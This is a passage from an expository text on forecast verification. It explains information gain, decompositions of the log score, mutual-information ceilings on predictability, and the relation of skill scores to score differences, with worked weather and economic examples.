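Another divergence, D(f‖b), measures how far the forecast is from the baseline and can be calculated without outcomes. Richard Kleeman proposed it in 2002 for studying predictability, meaning how far ahead the weather or climate can be usefully forecast, and researchers in that field often use it. They reason that a forecast very close to climatology adds little to what people already knew.

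*On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (Jupp, Lowe and colleagues, 2011) uses a scaled version to colour maps of seasonal rainfall forecasts for South America, which give probabilities for below-normal, near-normal and above-normal rain. A place where the forecast equals climatology is white, and the colour deepens as the two diverge. Forecasters have to draw such a map before the season begins, so they need a measure that doesn't depend on the outcomes.

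But D(f‖b) is the gain that the forecaster should expect if their own probabilities are right, as Lad and Sanfilippo note. One can call it the claimed information, and the actual gain the delivered information. The two compare as follows when the true probability is 70 per cent and the baseline is 50 per cent.

| Forecast | Claimed (bits) | Delivered (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
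| 70% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| 95% | 0.71 | −0.35 |

The claimed information keeps rising as the forecaster becomes more confident, but the delivered information peaks when the forecast equals the true probability and turns negative at about 86 per cent. A forecaster who says 95 per cent claims 0.71 bits and delivers −0.35, so their audience would have been better off with the coin flip, even though rain was more likely than not. A cautious forecaster who says 60 per cent delivers three times the information they claim.

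Claims of this kind cannot settle an argument between two forecasters, so their forecasts have to be compared with outcomes. Lad and Sanfilippo prove that when two forecasters disagree, each always expects to outscore the other. A forecaster who says 95 per cent expects to lead by 0.71 bits, while a rival who believes 50 per cent expects to lead by 1.20 bits.

The gap between the two quantities is

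claimed − delivered = Σ [f(y) − p(y)] log [f(y) / b(y)]

It is zero when the forecast equals the truth. If the baseline is the same every time, as climatology is for a fixed season, the forecasts only need to be calibrated for the averages over many occasions to agree. Averaging over the outcomes then gives the same result as averaging over the stated probabilities.

When the baseline varies, the average gain a calibrated forecaster claims can differ from the gain they deliver. Suppose a forecaster says 30 per cent every day, and it rains on 30 per cent of days. The baseline uses yesterday's weather, and correctly gives 10 per cent on half of the days and 50 per cent on the other half. The forecaster claims an average of 0.17 bits, because 30 per cent is some way from both 10 and 50, but delivers −0.15 bits, because the forecast differs from the baseline only in ignoring yesterday's weather.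 For the two averages to agree, the forecast has to be calibrated separately on the days when the baseline gives 10 per cent and on the days when it gives 50.

### Resolution and miscalibration

A forecast's information gain can be low because the forecaster failed to tell rainy days from dry ones, or because they told them apart but assigned the wrong probabilities. Allan Murphy separated these two faults for the Brier score in 1973. Weijs and colleagues did the same for the log score, first in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* and then in their paper on hydrology.

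They sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Let group k have nₖ of the N forecasts, a stated probability of fₖ and an observed frequency of oₖ, and let o be the frequency over all the days together. The three parts are

uncertainty = H(o)

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ D(oₖ‖o)

reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ D(oₖ‖fₖ)

and the mean log score is uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

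Uncertainty is the entropy of the overall frequency, which depends on the weather and not on the forecaster. Resolution is the mutual information between forecasts and outcomes, and it is large when the groups have very different frequencies. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a higher value is worse and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a value of zero.

Climatology says o every day. It has no resolution and no miscalibration, so its score is just the uncertainty, as *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes for proper scores in general. Subtracting the forecast's score from climatology's therefore gives

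gain over climatology = resolution − miscalibration

Weijs and colleagues call the two terms correct information and wrong information.

The town has rain on 30 per cent of days: never on one half of the days, and 60 per cent of the time on the other half. The table shows the results for four forecasters in bits. The first cannot tell the two halves apart. The other three can do so perfectly, but they report different probabilities of rain.

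| Says on dry half / wetter half | Claimed | Resolution | Miscalibration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% / 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10% / 80% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 80% / 10% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.70 | −1.31 |

The last forecaster has the labels backwards and does far worse than climatology. Their resolution is still 0.40 bits, because resolution depends on how the forecasts sort the days, not on the numbers attached to them. Relabeling the forecasts would recover the full 0.40 bits. For this reason, Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, regard resolution as the true predictive ability of a forecasting system. Forecasters can use past errors to correct miscalibration if the errors keep following the same pattern, but such corrections do not add resolution.

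But a user who has to act on the forecasts as issued gets the gain, not the resolution. Reporting resolution alone would give the second, third and fourth forecasters equal credit.

The simple formula also depends on how the climatology is defined. Here the frequency o comes from the same days as the forecasts, so no forecaster could have known it in advance. If the climatology came from a wetter decade and gave a frequency of 50 per cent, it would be miscalibrated by D(0.3‖0.5) = 0.12 bits, and every gain in the table would be 0.12 bits higher. A baseline that changes from day to day, such as an autoregression, also has some resolution. The uncertainty still cancels, and the gain is the forecast's resolution minus its miscalibration, less the same difference for the baseline.

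The groups must also be large enough to give meaningful frequencies. If every forecast probability is different, each group contains one day and has an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The forecaster then appears to have perfect resolution and very poor calibration. The gain is unaffected because calculating it doesn't require groups, but splitting it into resolution and calibration is no longer useful.

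*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in this way, not just the logarithmic one.

### Normal forecasts and the mean squared error

A point forecast has no information gain until someone adds a spread to it. Weijs and colleagues conclude that people who use point forecasts must be supplying the missing uncertainty themselves or have a particular decision in mind. If the spread follows a normal curve, as in the office electricity example, the gain is closely related to the mean squared error.

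If the curve has a standard deviation of s, and the forecast has a mean squared error of M, the expected log score in bits is

½ log₂(2πs²) + M / (2 s² ln 2)

The first term penalises a wide curve, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the stated spread. Roulston and Smith derive this for a normally distributed truth, where M is the true variance plus the square of the forecast's bias. The score is lowest when s² = M. A forecaster who can't remove a bias should therefore widen the curve to allow for it.

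With s² = M, the expected score simplifies to ½ log₂(2πeM). Doing the same for the baseline and subtracting makes the constants cancel:

gain = ½ log₂(M of baseline / M of forecast)

The ratio inside the logarithm is one over the relative mean squared error, RM. In terms of root mean squared errors (RMSE), the formula is

gain = −log₂(RMSE of forecast / RMSE of baseline)

so when the baseline is the random walk, the gain is minus the logarithm of Theil's U. Halving the mean squared error is worth half a bit, and halving the typical error is worth a whole one. The Phillips curve with unemployment, which had an RM of 0.88 before 1984 and 1.48 afterwards, would go from a gain of 0.09 bits to a loss of 0.28 if its forecasts and the autoregression's had come with correct normal spreads.

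For the office, the squared errors on those nine days added up to 28 for AR(1) and 40 for the random walk, so the gain of AR(1) over the random walk was ½ log₂(40/28) = 0.26 bits. The formula is exact here because each curve's variance equals its mean squared error on the same days.

The condition that both spreads are correct matters a great deal. Suppose the baseline's typical error is 2 degrees and the forecast's is 1 degree, which should give a gain of 1 bit. If the forecaster states a standard deviation of half a degree, the gain falls to −0.16 bits. The forecast is twice as accurate as the baseline and still loses, because it is twice as confident as it should be. Stating 2 degrees, which is too wide by the same factor, leaves a gain of 0.54 bits. In general, if r is the mean squared error divided by the stated variance, a wrong spread costs

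(r − 1 − ln r) / (2 ln 2) bits

which grows much faster when the curve is too narrow than when it is too wide.

Jewson's *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* shows that this complication disappears when two normal forecasts have the same constant spread. The log score and the mean squared error then always rank the forecasts in the same order. The two scores can disagree only when the spreads differ or change over time.

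A changing spread can contain a lot of information that the mean squared error doesn't register. Imagine a forecaster whose central values are the same as the baseline's. Half of the days are easy, with a typical error of 1 degree, and half are hard, with a typical error of 7. The mean squared error is (1 + 49)/2 = 25 for both, so RM is 1 and the forecaster seems to have added nothing. But the baseline states a standard deviation of 5 degrees every day, while the forecaster knows which days are which and states 1 or 7. The gain is

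log₂ 5 − ½ (log₂ 1 + log₂ 7) = 0.92 bits

Converting a published RM into bits is therefore reasonable when the errors are roughly normal with a steady spread. If the spread varies and the forecaster can predict the variation, the conversion will miss part of the information gain.

### Who developed the measure

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published their divergence in 1951. In September of that year, the statistician I. J. Good gave a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, which he published in 1952 as *Rational Decisions*. Good proposed the logarithmic score to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and mentioned its connection with information theory. He also suggested that the British weather service's funding should vary with its score.

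Meteorologists mostly used the Brier score for the next fifty years. In 2002, Roulston and Smith brought back the logarithmic score under the name "ignorance" and interpreted it as the length of a message. Suppose one person knows the outcome and has to send it to another who has only the forecast. If they agree on the most efficient code for that forecast, the log score is the length of the message in bits. The information gain is the number of bits per message they save by basing the code on the forecast instead of the baseline. Roulston and Smith also stated that a forecast's skill relative to another is the difference between their scores, since information is additive.

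Peirolo (2011), in *Information gain as a score for probabilistic forecasts*, named this difference "information gain" and used climatology as the baseline. Lawson (2025), in *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal*, suggested using it in an American forecasting contest for students and professionals, with a baseline built from several weather models. The contest's current rules give one penalty point for each degree Fahrenheit of error and half a point for each knot of error in wind speed, which is an arbitrary weighting. Lawson argues that the organisers could add up gains for temperature, wind and rain without such a weighting, because all the gains are measured in bits. A journal rejected the proposal after mixed reviews.

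The name "information gain" still causes confusion. Jupp and colleagues use it for the scaled claimed information, which can be high for a forecast that turns out badly. Bonavita and Geer's "Forecast Information" is the component of a forecast's departure from climatology in the direction of the actual departure, divided by the size of the actual departure. It uses no logarithms and equals 1 for a perfect forecast, so it can't be compared with a gain in bits.

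## How much of a gain is new information?

A forecast can beat a univariate baseline because the forecaster has information that isn't in the series' own past, such as next month's orders or a radar image, or because the baseline makes poor use of that past. The information gain includes both effects. To separate them, we can use mutual information, which measures how much a forecaster could learn about the outcome from each set of data.

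### The largest possible gain over climatology

The mutual information between an outcome Y and some data X is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the climatological distribution, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. In the town where half the days have no chance of rain and the other half have a 60 per cent chance, knowing which kind of day it is lowers the entropy from 0.881 bits to an average of 0.485 bits. The difference, 0.40 bits, is the mutual information, which appeared earlier as the forecaster's resolution.

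Mutual information is zero only when the outcome is independent of the data. *Predictability in a changing climate* (DelSole and Tippett, 2017) defines such an outcome as unpredictable. A coin toss is unpredictable in this sense because nothing a forecaster normally observes before the toss would change the forecast of 50 per cent heads, even though that forecast is correct.

The best possible forecast from X is the true distribution of Y given X, and its expected log score is H(Y | X). Any other forecast f pays an extra divergence on top of that, while climatology scores H(Y). Subtracting gives

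gain over climatology = I(Y; X) − average D(truth given X ‖ f)

The divergence is never negative, so nobody who forecasts from X can gain more than I(Y; X) on average. Timothy DelSole established this for climate prediction in 2004. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, restates it for forecasting in general and stresses the practical consequence that a more complex model can shrink the divergence, but only more data can raise the limit. Before weather satellites, for example, many hurricanes over the ocean went unseen, so forecasters had little chance of predicting where they would reach land.

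The ceiling equals the mutual information only under the log score. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a reason to prefer such a score. Suppose half of the town's rain is light and half is heavy, and the forecaster's data don't help tell which. Merging "light" and "heavy" into "rain" then loses nothing the data could have predicted, so it shouldn't make the data look more valuable. Under the log score, the data are worth 0.40 bits with either set of categories. Under the Brier score, summed over the categories, they are worth 0.135 with three categories and 0.18 with two. Jiao and colleagues prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, any measure of benefit that meets this requirement must be the mutual information, apart from a constant factor. For yes/no events, other scores also meet it,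 including the Brier score.

Climate researchers often calculate the ceiling from a model, without using outcomes. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2012) did this in *Information-based potential predictability of the Asian summer monsoon in a coupled model*. They used 28 years of retrospective forecasts from an American climate model and compared the spread of 15 runs with the model's own climatology. They call the result potential predictability because it describes how well the model could forecast a world that behaved exactly like the model. The real ceiling could be higher or lower. According to *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II*, the information that forecasts convey about real outcomes, measured as mutual information, can't exceed the predictability of either the true system or the forecasting system.

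### The ceiling at different horizons

For an AR(1) series with normal errors, the ceiling on a forecast h steps ahead has a simple formula. The correlation between the latest value and the target is φ^h, which leaves a share 1 − φ^(2h) of the variance unexplained, so the ceiling is

−½ ln(1 − φ^(2h)) nats

Once the latest value of an AR(1) series is known, earlier values add no information about its future, so they don't raise the ceiling. The table gives the ceiling in bits for the two values of φ that Catt uses.

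| Steps ahead | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.03 |

With φ = 0.3, even a perfect univariate forecast is barely better than climatology after the first step. With φ = 0.95, it can stay better for many steps. Catt puts the ceiling on this gain above 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) through ten steps, but by the paper's own formula, the ceiling falls below that level after four.

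The ceiling can also rise again at longer horizons. In Catt's example, each value in a monthly series depends on the previous month, with a coefficient of 0.5, and on the same month a year earlier, with a coefficient of 0.8. For a forecaster who knows only the latest value, the ceiling is 0.21 bits one month ahead and practically zero at six months. At twelve months it is 0.74 bits, because the latest value is then from the same month a year before the target. A forecaster who stopped at the first horizon where the ceiling was practically zero would therefore miss the twelve-month horizon, which is the most predictable.

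This rebound occurs because the forecast uses only one past value. A forecaster who knows the whole past can look up last year's value for any target month, so their ceiling at six months is also 0.74 bits. Given the whole past of a stationary series, the ceiling never rises with the horizon, because forecasting further ahead is like forecasting the same value without the most recent observations. A univariate baseline for seasonal data therefore needs at least a year of memory before a gain over it is much evidence that other data add information.

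### What the past tells and what other data add

A forecaster who has the series' own past and also some other data X has a higher ceiling than one who has only the past. The chain rule for mutual information splits the higher ceiling into two parts:

I(Y; past, X) = I(Y; past) + I(Y; X | past)

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the information X adds about Y once the past is known. A baseline that makes perfect use of the past gains I(Y; past) over climatology. Any forecast can gain at most I(Y; X | past) over that baseline, and this is what "new information" means in this section.

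Consider an AR(1) series with φ = 0.8 and random shocks with a variance of 1. The variance of the series is 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.78, which falls to 1.0 for someone who knows the past. Suppose a leading indicator, such as new orders in a forecast of production, reveals part of the coming shock and reduces the variance to 0.8. If everything is normal, each ceiling is half the base-2 logarithm of a ratio of variances:

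what the past tells = ½ log₂(2.78 / 1.0) = 0.74 bits

what the indicator adds = ½ log₂(1.0 / 0.8) = 0.16 bits

The gains add up to 0.90 bits, which equals ½ log₂(2.78 / 0.8). A forecaster could get more than four fifths of this gain over climatology without using the indicator.

The indicator's value depends on what the forecaster already knows. It is unrelated to the series' past, so on its own it reduces the variance only from 2.78 to 2.58, a gain of 0.05 bits over climatology. The gain is three times as large for a forecaster who has already removed the predictable part of the series. By contrast, a survey that merely reproduces last month's figure gains 0.74 bits over climatology but adds nothing to a forecast that already uses past values. Ranking the two by their gains over climatology would favour the survey, while a good univariate baseline would show that only the indicator contains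 new information.

Some of the information in a series' past values may also be in the other data. Counting the past values first gives the baseline credit for all of this shared information. This convention is sensible when past values are nearly free and the other data are not, which was Mincer and Zarnowitz's reason for using extrapolation as their benchmark.

DelSole and Tippett use the same device to separate slow changes in climate from fast ones. Their "conditional climatology" is a baseline conditioned on all observations up to some earlier date. During a drought that lasts for decades, a forecaster could beat ordinary climatology for years just by predicting that the drought will continue. A baseline conditioned on observations through last year already predicts the drought, so a gain over it must come from what has happened since.

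New information can also help at only some horizons. In another of Catt's examples, a monthly series is predictable from its own past up to four months ahead and again from eleven to thirteen months ahead. An indicator correlated with the series six to eight months ahead would add nothing to next month's forecast, but would make those three horizons worth modelling too.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

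Economists and neuroscientists know this conditional term under other names. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed that one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what all other available information allows. In the simplest case that other information is just the second series' own past. This gave researchers a test with a yes or no answer. As Jiao and colleagues recount, John Geweke objected in 1982 that the literature was full of such tests but had hardly tried to measure how strong the dependence was. He proposed

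F = ln(variance given own past / variance given both pasts)

where the variances are those of the errors of the best linear predictions. If the indicator's information comes from its own past values, F is ln(1.0 / 0.8) = 0.22 in the example above.

The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000 to measure how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about a second series, beyond what the second series' own past does. This is I(Y; X | past), where Y is the second series and X is the past of the first. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Geweke's measure is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats when the series are jointly normal. In bits, the transfer entropy is half the base-2 logarithm of the same ratio of variances, as given in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger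 causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026). A Geweke measure of 0.22 nats therefore corresponds to a transfer entropy of 0.11 nats, or the 0.16 bits already found.

Geweke's measure and transfer entropy can differ when the series aren't normally distributed. If a forecaster can use an indicator to predict how uncertain tomorrow's value is, but not its expected value, the squared error of the best prediction stays the same and Geweke's measure is zero. Transfer entropy is positive because the forecaster can use the indicator to widen or narrow the forecast distribution.

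Neither measure establishes causation in the ordinary sense. A falling barometer helps predict rain, for example, but changing its reading would not prevent the rain. Barnett and colleagues point out that the only unambiguous way to identify a physical cause is to disturb the system and watch what happens.

Researchers also estimate Geweke's measure differently from an information gain. They usually fit both regressions to the same data they use to compare the errors, and the larger regression never fits that data worse. The estimate therefore cannot be negative, even when the second series is useless, whereas a gain calculated from forecasts issued in advance can be negative.

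### The three parts of a measured gain

Real baselines and real models both fall short of the best forecast their data allow. Each one's expected log score is the entropy that remains given its data plus a divergence, which one can call its shortfall:

baseline's score = H(Y | past) + baseline's shortfall

model's score = H(Y | past, X) + model's shortfall

The gain is the baseline's score minus the model's, and the difference between the two entropies is the conditional mutual information. So

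measured gain = new information + baseline's shortfall − model's shortfall

The identity holds for the expected gain, before any sampling error.

For the same series with φ = 0.8 and the leading indicator, a random walk baseline has a mean squared error of 1.11. If a model has an error of 0.90 where 0.80 was possible, and both forecasts have the right spread, the measured gain is ½ log₂(1.11 / 0.90) = 0.152 bits. This is close to the 0.161 bits of new information only because the baseline's shortfall and the model's nearly cancel. The table shows two other ways to get the same gain.

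| Case | New information | Baseline's shortfall | Model's shortfall | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator used fairly well, random-walk baseline | 0.161 | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.152 |
| No other data, model is an AR(1), random-walk baseline | 0 | 0.152 | 0 | 0.152 |
| Very informative data used badly, best univariate baseline | 0.500 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.152 |

The middle row is an AR(1) series with φ = 0.62. The model has no information that the baseline lacks, and its whole gain comes from moving the forecast part of the way back to the mean. In the bottom row, the modellers have excellent data but waste most of it. Better data would help in the middle case and a better method would help in the bottom one, but the measured gain is the same in all three rows. That gain depends on three unknown quantities, none of which can be calculated without the true distributions.

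A baseline can fall short because its curve has the wrong shape, as well as the wrong centre. The forecaster who knew which days had a typical error of 1 degree and which had 7 gained 0.92 bits over a normal curve of fixed width. If the series' past gives no clue to which days are hard to forecast, the best univariate forecast is an equal mixture of the forecaster's two curves. This mixture has a sharp peak and long tails, and it would beat the normal curve by 0.38 bits without any knowledge of the individual day. In that case, only about 0.53 of the 0.92 bits were new information.

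The gain can be negative even when the data contain new information. A forecaster who relied on the leading indicator and ignored the series' past would have a mean squared error of 2.58 and do worse than a correct AR(1) by 0.68 bits. The indicator still contains 0.16 bits of information that the AR(1) lacks, but the model's shortfall of 0.84 bits outweighs them.

Because a shortfall is never negative, the identity implies that the measured gain over the best possible univariate forecast is at most the new information. A positive expected gain over that baseline therefore proves that the other data contained new information, but this doesn't follow if the baseline is weaker. Researchers can't be sure that they have found the best univariate forecast, but they can try several strong ones and see whether the gain persists. They can also fit the same type of model with and without the other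 data. The version without it serves as the univariate baseline, and flaws common to both versions partly cancel.

Another approach is to estimate the mutual information directly from the data, before building any model. Catt recommends this mainly for forecasts from a series' own past, with at most three past values and at least 200 observations, because the estimates become unreliable with more variables. In Catt's test on more than 42,000 series, the mutual information estimated from the earlier part of a series had rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.72 with later percentage forecast errors for five of six sampling frequencies. More predictable series tended to have smaller errors, but there were many exceptions. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, suggests that forecasters decide in advance what gain would justify the work and skip the horizons where the ceiling on the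 gain is below that threshold.

### Predictability under other losses

Someone who scores forecasts by squared or absolute error can't use mutual information as an exact ceiling. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, propose a measure that works with almost any loss. It compares the expected loss of the best forecast j steps ahead with that of the best forecast at a much longer horizon k:

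P = 1 − (expected loss at j) / (expected loss at k)

The long-horizon forecast takes the place of climatology. If a series is pure noise, forecasts are equally bad at every horizon and P is 0. For a random walk, the squared error grows in proportion to the horizon, so P is 1 − j/k. Climatology would be useless as a baseline for a random walk, which has no fixed long-run distribution. Theil's U is a similar ratio, but with the no-change forecast's error in the denominator.

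Diebold and Kilian applied the measure to quarterly American investment since the Second World War, with squared error as the loss and k set to 40 quarters. Using only the past of each series, they found that private investment had a predictability of nearly 80 per cent one quarter ahead, falling to about 20 per cent at one year and essentially zero beyond two years. Changes in inventories were virtually unpredictable after a year, while the predictability of investment in structures was still above 20 per cent after five. The confidence intervals were often wide, and the estimate for structures was among the less certain.

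If the errors are normal and the ten-year forecast has settled at the long-run distribution, these percentages convert into bits by the formula −½ log₂(1 − P). Private investment's own past then provides at most about 1.2 bits of information for a forecast one quarter ahead and about 0.16 bits for one a year ahead. These limits don't measure how much interest rates or business surveys would add.

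Professional forecasters have access to such data, and their results set a rough limit on how much it helps in practice. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2017) tested whether the squared errors of forecasts in a large international survey were smaller than the variance of the series, and concluded that the forecasts were barely informative beyond two to six quarters. This doesn't prove that the ceiling is near zero at longer horizons, since the forecasters' shortfall may have been about as large as the ceiling.

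### Forecastability of infectious diseases

Epidemiologists have begun to ask whether forecasts do poorly in some seasons because those seasons are harder to forecast. In *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, White and León (2026) measured how forecastable a series is with a score based on its component frequencies. The score is 0 per cent for pure noise, which contains all frequencies equally, and 100 per cent for a perfect sine wave, which contains only one. Like mutual information, the score describes the series rather than the forecaster, but it measures regularity instead of shared information.

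For influenza hospital admissions in California, forecastability ranged from 19.5 per cent in the 2021–22 season to 41.6 per cent in 2017–18. Seasons with higher peaks were more forecastable. Larger populations were also more forecastable, probably because random fluctuations partly average out with more patients.

White and León then compared forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza admissions from an ensemble, the median of many teams' forecasts, with those from a random-walk baseline. The forecasts covered American states and the whole country over two seasons. Their main score was the weighted interval score, which penalises wide prediction intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. For both diseases in both seasons, the ensemble's advantage over the baseline was larger where forecastability was higher. For COVID-19 in 2022–23, forecastability ranged from 10 per cent in Idaho to 30 per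 cent for the whole country, and a difference of that size was associated with a drop of about 0.23 in the ratio of ensemble score to baseline score.

White and León attribute this to the ensemble getting better while the baseline stayed much the same. That fits the baseline's interval scores, which had no consistent relationship with forecastability, but not its absolute errors. In three of the four combinations of disease and season in their regressions, the baseline's mean absolute error fell significantly as forecastability rose.

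The three-part identity suggests one reason why the advantage might grow. White and León's score uses only the series, so it can't measure new information from other data, such as case counts in a forecast of deaths. But a more regular series has more structure that a random walk doesn't use, which increases the baseline's shortfall. An ensemble that used this structure would gain a larger advantage without any information beyond the series' own past.

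The forecastability score has weaknesses as a guide to difficulty. White and León calculated it from complete seasons, whereas forecasters had only the data up to the time of each forecast. It also rises when the same admissions are added up over longer windows, and it would be low for a new variant with no history of regular cycles, even if a simple transmission model could predict the outbreak well. White and León propose using forecastability to adjust forecast scores when comparing seasons. This could stop forecasters from getting credit for an easy season, but it would not show whether their gains came from new data or from a baseline that missed the pattern.

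## Should the improvement be a difference, a ratio or a share of perfection?

An information gain is a difference between two scores. Many published comparisons use a ratio instead, as White and León did for the COVID-19 ensemble, and meteorologists often prefer a third form, the skill score. Let F be the forecast's average score, B the baseline's, and P the score of a perfect forecast, which gives the exact outcome with certainty. When lower scores are better, the three forms are

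difference = B − F

ratio = F / B

skill score = (B − F) / (B − P)

The skill score is the share of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score that the forecast closes. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline and negative for one that does worse. On most measures a perfect score is zero, and the skill score is then 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the baseline's. The ten temperature forecasts had an MAE of 2.4 degrees, against 4.6 for persistence. The difference is therefore 2.2 degrees, the ratio 0.52 and the skill score 48 per cent.

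### The case for the skill score

The skill score has no units and can be read as a percentage, which most people understand. The ECMWF and the UK Met Office both use skill scores as headline measures, as Wheatcroft notes in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019).

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, defend reporting the improvement as a percentage. They argue that few people could say whether a fall in the CRPS from 1.31 to 1.18 matters. A forecasting office told that this is a 10 per cent improvement might adopt the new method, whereas it might decide that 1 per cent isn't worth the effort. They also suspect that researchers publish p-values instead of confidence intervals partly because a confidence interval for a difference in scores is hard to interpret.

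But percentages based on different scores aren't comparable, as Wheatcroft warns. Pohle and colleagues tested a model of American output growth, inflation and interest rates with and without coefficients that drift over time. Allowing the drift improved the point forecasts by about 1.8 per cent and the density forecasts by about 6.2 per cent. The first figure is a reduction in squared error, while the second comes from a score related to the CRPS, which grows in proportion to the error. A 1.8 per cent reduction in squared error shrinks the typical error by only 0.9 per cent, so the gap between the two improvements is larger than it looks.

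### Perfection is usually out of reach

Wheatcroft first objects that a perfect score is usually unattainable. Weather forecasters start from imperfect observations, so even a flawless model of the atmosphere would give them a range of possible outcomes. The skill score therefore counts uncertainty that the forecaster could not have removed as a shortcoming of the forecast.

This effect can be large, as in the town with two kinds of day. The forecaster who says 0 per cent on dry days and 60 per cent on the others has a Brier score of 0.12, against 0.21 for climatology, which is a skill score of 43 per cent. Nobody with the same information could do any better, although the skill score makes it look as if more than half of the possible improvement remains.

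Wheatcroft prefers to replace P with the score of the best possible probability forecast, which would give this forecaster 100 per cent. Nobody knows that score outside invented examples. Pohle and colleagues agree that the true upper limit is usually unknown and depends on how predictable the series is.

This is a good reason not to read a skill score as a measure of how much a forecast can still improve. It is a weaker reason to choose another form, because a difference doesn't measure that either.

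### A share of the possible bits

Wheatcroft also objects that the share can be hard to interpret, while granting that it reads naturally for the mean absolute error (MAE). If the forecast's MAE is 3 and the baseline's is 4, the skill score is 25 per cent, and the average distance between forecast and outcome has fallen by a quarter. If 3 and 4 are mean *squared* errors, the skill score is still 25 per cent, but the root mean squared error has fallen by only 13 per cent.

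Wheatcroft argues that the share has no useful meaning for the log score. Suppose a baseline gives the outcome a probability of 1/2 and a forecast gives it 0.71. Their log scores are 1 bit and 0.5 bits, so the forecast has gained half of the possible bits. If the baseline instead gives the outcome 1/16 and the forecast gives it 1/4, the scores are 4 bits and 2 bits, and the share is again one half. But the first forecast raised the probability of the outcome by a factor of 1.4 and the second by a factor of 4, a difference that would matter a great deal to a gambler betting at the baseline's odds. This difference shows in the gains, which are 0.5 and 2 bits, but not in the shares.

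The share of perfection has some useful meaning if the log score is interpreted, as Roulston and Smith do, as the length of a message. Under this interpretation, the share is the percentage by which the forecast shortens the message. That would interest someone paying for data transmission, but few users of forecasts are in that position.

### Changing the units

The share of perfection doesn't work when the log score comes from a density. A perfect forecast would have an infinite density at the outcome, so P is minus infinity and the formula gives every ordinary forecast a skill score of zero. Setting P to zero instead gives 1 − F/B, which depends on the units in which the outcome is measured.

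Suppose a temperature forecast scores 2 bits and its baseline 3 bits when temperatures are in Celsius. One Celsius degree covers 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, so switching to Fahrenheit divides the density by 1.8 and raises each log score by log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. The table shows the same two forecasts in these and other units.

| Unit | Forecast (bits) | Baseline (bits) | 1 − F/B | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
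| A thousandth of a degree Celsius | 11.97 | 12.97 | 8% | 1 |
| One degree Fahrenheit | 2.85 | 3.85 | 26% | 1 |
| One degree Celsius | 2 | 3 | 33% | 1 |
| Four degrees Celsius | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If temperature is measured in units of eight degrees, the baseline scores zero and the ratio is undefined. Pohle and colleagues explain that a ratio needs a meaningful zero. This is also why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. They favour skill scores for other scoring rules but, like Wheatcroft, advise against them for the log scores of densities.

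For errors in degrees, unlike log scores, changing the unit alters the difference but not the ratio. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both MAEs by 1.8, which leaves their ratio at 0.52 but changes the difference from 2.2 degrees to 4.0. The CRPS behaves the same way. A difference between log scores is already the logarithm of a ratio, because logarithms turn division into subtraction.

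The gain also stays the same when the scale is stretched unevenly, for example by forecasting the logarithm of a case count instead of the count. Such a change adds a term to each log score, but the term depends only on the outcome, so it cancels in the difference. Other scores can rank forecasters differently after the change. Suppose there are 100 cases, and one forecaster predicted 150 and another 60. For point forecasts the CRPS is the absolute error, so the second forecaster does better, with an error of 40 against 50. With base-2 logarithms of the counts, the errors are 0.58 for the first forecaster and 0.74 for the second, so the first does better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score in an evaluation, partly because changing the scale doesn't change how it ranks forecasts.

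### Chains of baselines

Gains add up along a chain of baselines. If climatology scores C, an autoregression R and a forecast F on the same outcomes,

C − F = (C − R) + (R − F)

The gains in the leading indicator example added up in this way. Because gains add, readers can also change the baseline after publication. If a paper gives only a forecast's gain over climatology, a reader who can score an autoregression against climatology on the same dates can subtract the autoregression's gain from the published one. The result is the forecast's gain over the autoregression.

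Error ratios multiply along a chain of forecasts, but skill scores neither add nor multiply. Suppose climatology has a typical error of 8 degrees, an autoregression 4 and a forecast 2. Each step has a skill score of 50 per cent relative to the one before, but the forecast's skill relative to climatology is 75 per cent, not 100. The first step seems to contribute 50 percentage points and the second only 25, although both halve the error. If the forecast distributions are normal with the correct spreads, each step contributes 1 bit.

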